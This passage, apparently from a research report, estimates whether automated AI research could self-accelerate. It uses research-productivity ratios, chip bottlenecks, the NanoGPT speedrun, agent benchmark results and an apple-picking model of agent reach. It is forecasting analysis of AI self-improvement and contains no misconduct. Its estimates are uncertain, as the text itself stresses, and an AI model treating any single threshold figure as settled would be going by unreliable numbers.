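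Japan ranks first in all three models, so that ranking is fairly secure, but the values of R0 are not, and Japan's varies sixfold between models. The values are large mainly because physicists keep using the diagrams for a long time, not because the diagrams spread unusually fast. In the two larger models, the best fit for the United States had physicists using them for 40 years, the longest time the search allowed. The data cover only six years, which is too short to show how long people keep using a method.

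Bettencourt and colleagues also concluded that the concept of recovery fits ideas badly. People have nothing like an immune system that clears ideas from their minds, and they write ideas down to make them last. A researcher can leave a topic while the method stays as useful as before. By 1953 Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluidity, but some of his students still used his diagrams.

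The data show no levelling off, so they are little help in estimating how many physicists were still susceptible. In the best fits for the United States, the number of susceptible physicists at the start was 114 in the simplest model, 479 with incubation, and 99 with incubation and sceptics. As with Covid-19, early growth is a poor guide to how many susceptible people remain.

If the curve had levelled off, that would have meant nearly every physicist who could use the diagrams was doing so, not that physicists had run out of things to calculate with them. A second-order calculation in the quantum theory of electromagnetism has about ten terms, and an eighth-order one has nearly a thousand. As more physicists learned the method, they found uses for it in other fields, such as solid-state physics. A method can therefore run out of new users and run out of ideas at very different times.

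Goffman's counts could mix the two, because authors leave the infected group whether they retire, lose interest or solve the problem, so a decline in mast-cell papers would not show which had happened. The same confusion could arise in AI research, which speeds up as more researchers take up AI tools. That boost stops growing once everyone uses them, even if most of the ideas are still to be found.

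## Statistics on research effort and progress

Goffman could count the scientists who wrote about mast cells, but he could not measure how much progress they made. Testing whether ideas are getting harder to find requires measures of both research effort and progress. Economists have assembled these for computer chips, crops, medicines and a few kinds of software. The leading AI laboratories publish little about their research effort, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

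### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method needs only the yearly growth of a technology and the yearly growth of the research effort behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive it from the Jones equation, in which the speed of research is proportional to L^λ · A^(−β). If A grows by the same percentage every year, that product has to stay constant. Growth in effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth of L equals β times the growth of A, and

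r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of L)

From 1948 to 2014, the productivity of the US economy (its output from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. The ratio of the first rate to the second, r, is 0.27, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 21 per cent. If AI systems did all the research on themselves, r would need to be above 1 for their progress to keep accelerating.

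The ratio r doesn't determine λ and β individually. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 has the same r, 1.25, as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. If AI systems did all the research, progress would accelerate in both fields, but each doubling of efficiency would speed up research by 15 per cent in the first and 7 per cent in the second.

The ratio is also an average over the whole period. Depletion would make r fall over time, but detecting that requires separate ratios for at least two periods, and most studies report only one ratio.

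### Chips, crops and medicines

The best-known study outside AI is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided research spending by the earnings of university graduates to get an effective number of researchers, and then divided the growth of each technology by that number. Research productivity fell sharply almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up the regular doubling of the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. (An unfinished draft from January 2017 gave the multiple as more than 75, and people still sometimes quote it.)

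The ratio of progress to effort suggests that the field is not as close to exhaustion as it looks. Chip density grew by around 35 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 doublings. The 18-fold rise in effort is only about four doublings, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 5. With the draft's 75-fold rise in effort, r would still be about 3.5.

The paper's online appendix (2019) gives estimates of β for each field, assuming λ is 1. The figures below come from a version in which researchers' wages rise one percentage point a year faster than in the main results. Bloom and colleagues tried this because the average graduate may become less talented as more people go to university, in which case the main method would overstate the growth in effective researchers.

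| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r (if λ is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of chip manufacturing | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 0.2 |

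Research productivity fell about as fast per year for chips as for soybeans. But chips improved around 30 times as fast, so each doubling of chip density made the next one only slightly harder. For a self-improving system, the fall per doubling matters, not the fall per year. The fall per doubling differs between the two fields by a factor of about 30, so the comparison gives no single β to apply to AI.

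The estimates also depend on which research one counts. With another measure of research spending, β falls from 6.4 to 3.8 for corn and from 1.8 to −1.7 for cotton. The negative value would mean that cotton research became easier. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light, an otherwise attractive case, because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out how to add up that research.

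Most of these figures are averages, but two of the series give some indication of whether ideas became harder to find at an increasing rate. In the 2017 draft, research productivity in the whole economy fell 48-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by about 5.3 per cent a year. It fell at about the same pace from the 1960s to the 2000s, apart from a pause between the 1980s and the 1990s, when economic growth recovered. But economic growth roughly halved over the whole period. If research effort grew at a similar rate throughout, r also halved, as depletion would predict.

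Drug research productivity, by contrast, partly recovered after falling. The appendix compares the number of new drugs approved by American regulators with the drug industry's research effort, which rose ninefold. The number of drugs per effective researcher had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but by 2014 it had recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level. The supply of susceptible people in a closed population can't recover like this. Either new kinds of drug research opened up or, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge is possible, the count of approvals is a poor measure of progress.

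### Do ideas get harder to find, or growth?

Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis with three decades of data on firms in China and Germany and also found falling research productivity. Critics mostly accept that growth per researcher has fallen but dispute whether scarcer ideas are the cause.

A review published by the OECD reports one objection, that studies of single technologies miss the creation of new ones. Steam engines may have run out of easy improvements, but electric motors followed. Bloom and colleagues answered this objection in the draft with figures for the whole economy, which should include the gains from new technologies. If new fields fully made up for old ones, a constant number of researchers would keep the economy growing steadily. In fact, growth did not rise even though the number of researchers rose enormously.

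The figures for the whole economy have the opposite weakness. Suppose an economy doubles both its researchers and its products. Each product has as many researchers and improves as fast as before, yet growth per researcher has halved. The studies of single products avoid this problem, and they also found that research productivity fell.

The possibility that growth slowed for reasons unrelated to ideas is harder to rule out. Economists estimate productivity growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain, so it also includes errors in the other data and changes in how well an economy uses its resources. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004, one of 3.6 per cent a year and one of about zero. With the same research effort, the first would give a sizeable r and the second an r of about zero. If American researchers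 were finding as many useful ideas as ever but businesses were getting less growth out of each, the economy's r would fall without any depletion.

Part of this dispute does not apply to AI, because algorithmic efficiency measures the improvement directly, and a self-improving system gains from the size of its improvements, however many ideas they took. But the dispute is a reason not to treat a falling r as proof that a field has run out of ideas.

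Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem when they refitted the American data. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together (their correlation was 0.974) that 67 years of data carried about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. They also fitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of the fits, more research slowed progress. A standard test could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They don't believe this, but they conclude that the data alone give little reason to think research drove American growth, and one needs other reasons to believe it did before trusting the published r of about 0.32.

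### The first estimates for software

Software is closer to what AI researchers work on, and it also has obvious one-time gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two that researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. Its developers record how much its playing strength rises with each new version and with more computing time. Doubling the computing time adds about 99 points of chess rating, so one can convert every gain in strength into a gain in efficiency. For research effort, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes.

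According to Epoch AI's summary, the estimate of r for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining process, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Because the estimate uses one β for the whole period, it would miss a depletion of the old design's easy improvements before 2020 if the neural network then made new ones available. The Stockfish record is detailed enough to fit the years before and after separately.

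Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, programs that solve logic puzzles, linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within given limits) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The median was above 1 in all four fields. However, each estimate used a single average rate of progress, so it can't show whether r was changing, and measured effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. The threshold of 1 also does not quite apply to computer vision or reinforcement learning. It is based on the assumption that greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the vision data measure how much computation a system needs to learn, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples it needs.

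### How fast AI algorithms improve

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software doubles in efficiency. It doubled every 15 or 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, and every 4 months in Go. For large language models, the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running the models halved about every 3.6 months, although part of that came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on 6 months for both training and running. They concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

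They also cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, not just AI. On very large problems, about a quarter of the algorithms had an average efficiency doubling time of less than a year, and another quarter took one to three years. Nearly half had hardly improved in decades. Some of these may already be close to the best possible method, as we would expect in a field with no headroom left. Estimates of r come only from fields that are still improving, so they reveal little about how often fields run out of headroom.

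Cunningham and colleagues list more recent estimates for language models. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and others also include the methods that make a trained model more useful. The last column shows the r that each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year, which is roughly how fast the laboratories' staff and chips have been growing.

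| What the estimate covers | Efficiency multiplies each year by | r (if effort triples each year) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, older average | 3 | 1.0 |
| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| All methods, higher estimate | 10 | 2.1 |

The choice of estimate alone can therefore put r above or below 1, and the uncertainty about effort is also large. A new field starts with few people, so a narrow count, such as the staff of the top laboratories, grows faster and gives a lower r than a broad count that includes university researchers whose ideas the laboratories use. If total effort only doubled every year, the third row's r would be 1.6.

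The higher rates in the last two rows don't show that progress is speeding up, because those estimates count methods that the others leave out. Nobody has yet published matching estimates of efficiency and effort for successive periods, so it's unclear whether r has fallen.

### Scarce chips as the counterpart of caution

A chip shortage can slow AI research much as people's caution slows an epidemic. Depletion of easy ideas lowers the research reproduction number by raising the hardening rate, whereas a chip shortage lowers it by reducing the gain, because AI researchers have more ideas than they can test.

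The effect is easy to work out if research effort is a product of the two inputs:

effort = (chips for experiments)^k × (researchers)^(1−k)

If a laboratory divides its research budget optimally, k is the share spent on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so k is about two thirds. Doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips then raises effort by only 26 per cent. The condition for an acceleration changes from r > 1 to (1−k)·r > 1, so r must exceed 3. No language-model estimate in the table meets this condition. The highest, r = 2.1, gives (1−k)·r = 0.7.

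That formula assumes that chips and researchers are moderately substitutable. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other. If they are good substitutes, the bottleneck disappears in the long run and the condition is r > 1 again, because AI researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing their experiments more carefully. If they are poor substitutes, research effort levels off at a ceiling set by the chips, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as progress accumulates. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

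One estimate of how easily AI companies can replace staff with computing power uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If a company responds by buying so much more computing power that the staff's share of its spending falls, it can evidently replace one with the other. In the data, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6 per cent rise in computing power per employee, which by this reasoning makes the two good substitutes.

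The second version of the model gave the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, not just computing power in general. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

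Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. Their weakest data point, a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, directly affects the choice. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of possible large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two estimates may draw the line between research and training differently, but such a large gap leaves the main input very uncertain.

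The past growth in chips also affects the estimates of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they all come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress they attribute to research may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it uses little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms in general improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

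Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that capability C depends on algorithms A and training chips T through

C = min(A, T) · T

With 100 units of chips, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them further doesn't raise capability until more chips arrive. Someone tracking capability would then see no progress, even though researchers were still finding better algorithms.

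Past data may overstate this dependence. Laboratories expected to have ever more chips, so they had reason to look for methods that work well on large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university groups do now. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be possible this way.

Researchers may also be able to do more with the same chips by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, finding methods that need less computing power, or making progress without experiments. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu don't count this effect, because better software also makes the largest models more powerful, so keeping up with them takes as many chips as before. The disagreement is about whether AI researchers need to experiment at the scale of the newest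 models or can learn what they need at a fixed scale, where every efficiency gain allows more experiments.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research can speed up only as fast as effective computing power grows or the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks, whichever is slower. Progress could therefore slow because a few remaining human tasks hold up everything else.

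These limits can ease, as caution can during an epidemic. Revenue from better AI systems pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by You and colleagues that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Outside pressure can also tighten the limits, much as governments can impose restrictions during an epidemic. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

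More chips would speed up research whether chips or ideas were the bottleneck. They would also increase the gain from each improvement in the AI researchers, but only if chips were the bottleneck. Randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and chips would test which one is the bottleneck, but it is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

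### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into one calculation. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests of AI systems into a single score. In this report's terms,

R_AI = r × 6.5 × u

where 6.5 is the number of index points that efficiency gains bring for each unit of ln A, and u is the proportional rise in research effort that one more point brings. They set r at 1. R_AI is then above one if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

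Tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, 7 points roughly triple it. Laboratories have needed that much growth in effort to triple efficiency each year, so AI could then replace the yearly growth in staff and chips, and progress would continue at the same pace. Above this 15 per cent threshold, progress would accelerate.

To estimate u, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives an R_AI of about 0.6. On these numbers, the feedback is real but would die out by itself.

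All of the inputs are weak. The r of 1 comes from estimates that efficiency and effort each triple every year. The efficiency figure dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining. With the tenfold estimate for all methods, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. With the 2.5-fold rate for the largest models, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

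The effort figure leaves out the chips that run AI researchers, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Total effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, in which case dividing the growth rates temporarily underestimates r. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and the growth rate of effort suddenly doubles. The growth rate of efficiency takes time to catch up, so the measured ratio drops at once to 0.5 and is still only about 0.9 a year later. An observer could mistake this drop for depletion, even though research had not become harder.

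The 6.5 comes from how the index rises with training chips. Cunningham and colleagues call it the best-measured input, but using it for algorithms assumes that doubling efficiency raises the index as much as doubling the chips. The finding that algorithms improve faster for larger models undermines this assumption. If better algorithms add fewer points without more chips, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

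The 9 per cent is the most doubtful number. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, not the one whose 16 points they divided by. The figure measures how much faster people work, but research also needs chips. If labour is a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 60 per cent, and u falls to about 3 per cent.

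One can also estimate u from spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI system. u is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For u to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be about half at the top of the range and practically all at the bottom. The share was probably still small in 2026, which agrees with the conclusion that the process is below one.

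The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think u has been rising. If u had risen linearly from zero, it would now be about 17 per cent, above the threshold, though the other problems with the estimate mostly push it down. Averaging r can cause the opposite error by masking a recent rise in difficulty. If r has fallen by a quarter since 2024, each index point would have to raise research effort by about 20 per cent instead of 15.

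## Experiments on fixed optimisation problems

Averages over whole fields can hide the fact that ideas are getting harder to find, and the leading laboratories publish little about their research effort. A public contest with a fixed goal partly avoids both problems because everyone works on the same task, every improvement is recorded, and the people who found the improvements can say roughly how long they took. In AI research, such a contest is the closest equivalent to the influenza outbreak that ran its course in a single boarding school.

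### The NanoGPT speedrun

Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips and ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. Participants can change almost everything else. In May 2024 the task took 45 minutes. By April 2026, 38 people had set 82 records, and the time had fallen to about 1.4 minutes.

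METR sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast, by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Techniques that participants adapted made it another 3 times as fast, and ideas they invented during the contest another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, a method for adjusting parameters during training, which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted.

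The contest began with a stock of ideas that other people had already found. METR estimated in July 2026 that all 82 records took about 1,650 hours of human work, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. The first 19 records account for around $50,000 of that, and each 1 per cent gain in that period took little more than an hour of work, or about $200. Since then, a 1 per cent gain has taken about 16 hours, or $2,500. Most of the work behind the early gains had gone into papers and software outside the contest, where METR could not count it, so this 12-fold rise overstates how sharply ideas became harder to find.

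### Sixteen hours for each 1 per cent

After that break, the cost of a 1 per cent gain hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation, a constant cost while efficiency doubles implies a β close to zero, which would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find. The cost would have risen by 74 per cent over the same range with a β of 0.8, and 64-fold with a β of 6, which is close to the estimate for American corn. METR found the stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

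In interviews, two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut the training time by 9.8 per cent, had taken about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. For one record, one contributor spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas, of which one worked. Each contributor had spent only a few thousand dollars on chips in total, so chips were not the obstacle.

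Both contributors nevertheless thought that the remaining ideas were thinning out. Their tools and intuition had improved with practice, which roughly cancelled the extra difficulty. Similarly, Re in an epidemic would stay level if the germ became more infectious as fast as it used up susceptible people. A β near zero therefore describes searchers who were getting better, and it would be higher for searchers of constant skill. This matters for estimates of R_AI, which already count better AI tools as part of the gain. If those tools helped offset the extra difficulty, using this β as well would count them twice.

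The other part of the evidence is weaker. METR asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how long each record had taken, based on the code and discussion. The estimates averaged 13 hours a record and showed no trend over time. METR then multiplied them by 1.58 to match the interviews. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about 7. Errors this large could easily hide a gradual rise in difficulty.

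The interviews also leave out some effort. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest in general. Spread over 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. The interviews also exclude people who tried but never set a record.

The same records also give a misleadingly low r, the returns to research. After record 19, cumulative effort rose fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, while training became 2.3 times as fast, or 1.2 doublings. This puts r at about 0.5, although a β near zero should make it very high. The estimate is low because it counts effort only from May 2024. With 5,000 hours added for the earlier research that participants drew on, cumulative effort would have risen by only a quarter, and r would be nearly 4. The effort needed for the next 1 per cent improvement is a better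 measure because it doesn't depend on when the count began.

### A sixfold jump

The speedrun has twice shown how hard it is to tell when ideas are running out. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after participants had applied many optimisations. It then fell by 20 per cent in three months.

A much bigger surprise came in October 2026, when Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a new kind of method. Participants had earlier worked the record down to 67.6 seconds, mostly in steps of less than 4 per cent, before a bundle of changes brought it to 39.9. Small models learn little from passages that appear only a few times in their training text. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table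 of what tends to follow each short sequence of words in a large body of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

At 16 hours for each 1 per cent, this sixfold speed-up would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than all the work on the first 82 records. Training could therefore still become at least 12 times faster in April 2026, and nothing in the steady number of hours needed for each small gain pointed to this. In Burtsev's terms, the participants had been using up the headroom of one approach, and a breakthrough moved the frontier outwards. The method may help large models less, but even in this contest, which was supposed to be a closed problem, the stock of ideas was much larger than it looked.

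### What agents have found

AI agents, which write code, run experiments and decide what to try next, have improved quickly at this task. In a 2025 test, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, agents struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already made, even with hints. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) had a language model write about 900 versions of that summer's leading program. The best version cut the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

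By April 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. One agent, described in *Aster* (2026), cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making better use of the chips' memory. Another, called Station, found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. METR classed none of the four ideas as deep, but said recent human records looked much the same. The records don't show how many agent runs failed or how much the successful ones cost.

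To measure progress for a known budget, METR gave agents up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on record 78 from March 2026. It tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the claimed improvements many times. The re-runs showed no gain from GPT-5 or Opus 4.1. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, equivalent to one or two human records. METR estimated that people would have gained 4 per cent for $10,000.

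Returns also diminished quickly. The oldest models found little and then stopped, while the newer ones gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. METR calls the budget at which agents and people make equal progress the expenditure horizon. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of how much people need to spend for each 1 per cent gain. If that is $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400.

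The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own logs. He rejected other changes as brittle, such as ending training as soon as the loss reached the target. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

### Newer models

The Decoder noted that METR had not tested the models released since, including Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports results for all three on a different track of the speedrun. On this track, agents can change only the optimiser (the method that adjusts the parameters) and related settings, and they aim to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned program that needed 3,290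 steps. The human record at the time was 2,600.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Agent time | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
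| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's runs, so METR's figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Its returns still diminished, as it saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next seven and a half days. These agents also started well behind the human record, so they could rediscover methods similar to published ones, whereas METR's agents started from a recent record.

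The models mostly found the same ideas, and Prime Intellect attributed the differences between them to how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Stronger models retested borderline results and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together, a small example of the recombination that Weitzman described.

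A gain half as large takes about four times as many runs to distinguish from chance, so improvements can become harder to confirm as gains shrink, even if plenty of ideas remain.

None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method. An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), tested more directly whether agents could produce one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, with access to what human participants were publishing. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But in a phase that allowed only novel ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents needed new human records to keep improving. By August, the human record was 2,600. Human discoveries seem to give the agents new easy improvements to find, as births add children who can catch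 measles.

An agent can also stall for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, apparently because the agents lost track of their work as their records grew. They spent the remaining time debugging and repeating similar experiments. Fable 5 was still improving after more than a week, so at least some of the earlier plateaus were probably caused by the agents' limits.

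Having the same AI system improve both old and recent methods would separate hardening from these limits. But when METR started agents from a five-minute record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 applied later records from its training data. Such recall would make old methods look easier to improve than they were, and so exaggerate the hardening. A fair test needs methods whose successors are not yet public, or models trained before the successors appeared.

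### The apple-picking model

Three months before METR published these agent runs, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, proposed a model in which agents make quick gains and then stall. People and a robot pick apples from the same tree. People can reach every apple, but the robot can reach only a share ℓ of them. The share of apples left on the tree is

unpicked = ℓ·exp(−q_H·x_H − q_A·x_A) + (1 − ℓ)·exp(−q_H·x_H)

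where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and q_H and q_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the apples within the agent's reach, which both can pick. The second is the apples that only people can pick. This resembles an epidemic that runs through the most susceptible people first, except that here people find all the apples equally easily. An apple is "low" only if the agent can reach it.

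Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and works ten times as fast as people for the same money, with q_A = 1 and q_H = 0.1.

| Units of spending | Picked by people alone | Picked by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 29% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% |

The agent has picked more apples than people would have for the same money until spending reaches about 3.4 units, which is its expenditure horizon. But it is best to switch to people after 1.35 units, when another unit of money brings in as many apples from people as from the agent. By then the agent has picked 22 per cent of the apples. People would have needed 2.5 units to pick that many, so the agent has saved about 1.2 units. After the switch, people pick a tenth of the remaining apples per unit of spending, as they would have without the agent. People alone would have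 needed 23 units to clear 90 per cent of the tree, so using the agent first cuts the total by 5 per cent.

Spending another 1.35 units on the same agent would pick only 6 per cent of the original apples. A new agent with a reach of 50 per cent would bring another fifth of the tree within range, and progress would jump again. Each generation of AI therefore brings a one-time jump, whereas in most models of AI research, better AI permanently speeds up progress. Actual progress would look smoother, because laboratories release new AI models often and agents also help people work faster.

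The model also shows that the same stock of ideas can harden in different ways for different searchers. Cunningham and Shetty connected the tree to Jones's equation by assuming that

A = [ln(1/unpicked)]^(1/β)

With people alone, ln(1/unpicked) is q_H·x_H, so efficiency rises as a constant power of effort and hardening is steady. The number of apples is finite, but people never run into a limit because the last apples are worth more and more. An agent working alone can never pick the apples above its reach, so its progress has a limit and its hardening rate rises. With a reach of 30 per cent, an agent with an unlimited budget would get only as far as people would with 3.6 units of spending.

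For self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty assumed that each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, and that the next generation's reach rises with the total number of apples picked. Progress without people then sustains itself only if

(density of apples just above the agent's reach) × (extra reach for each extra apple) > 1

If apples were spread evenly, the density would be 1. Suppose it is 0.6 and picking 1 per cent of the apples adds two points of reach, so the product of the two is 1.2. An extra 10 points of reach then yields 6 per cent of the apples, which adds 12 points of reach, and each later step is 1.2 times the one before. If the agents then enter a part of the tree where the density is 0.4, the product falls to 0.8, and the steps shrink from 12 points to 9.6 and then 7.7.

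This product works like a reproduction number for research, but it can rise as well as fall as research moves to harder ideas, so reaching a level of difficulty with many ideas could restart an acceleration. We can tell from past gains how many easier ideas there were, but not how many slightly harder ones there are.

### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left an agent running for two days on a small training program that he had already tuned by hand. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent kept about 20 changes, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said that the changes were real and that he had missed them, but that they were not groundbreaking. Most adjusted constants, and one kind only changed the random seed,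 which is more like luck than an idea.

The gap between this 11 per cent and the 1.5 per cent Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's runs is weak evidence about which agent was better, because the starting points were different. One person had tuned Karpathy's program, whereas dozens had worked on the speedrun. There is also no estimate of how long people would have needed to find the same 11 per cent.

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best. Cunningham and Shetty note that it made a key routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and found a way to schedule jobs that freed 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. These gains directly help AI research, but if the routine took up a tenth of training time, the speed-up would shorten training by only about 2 per cent.

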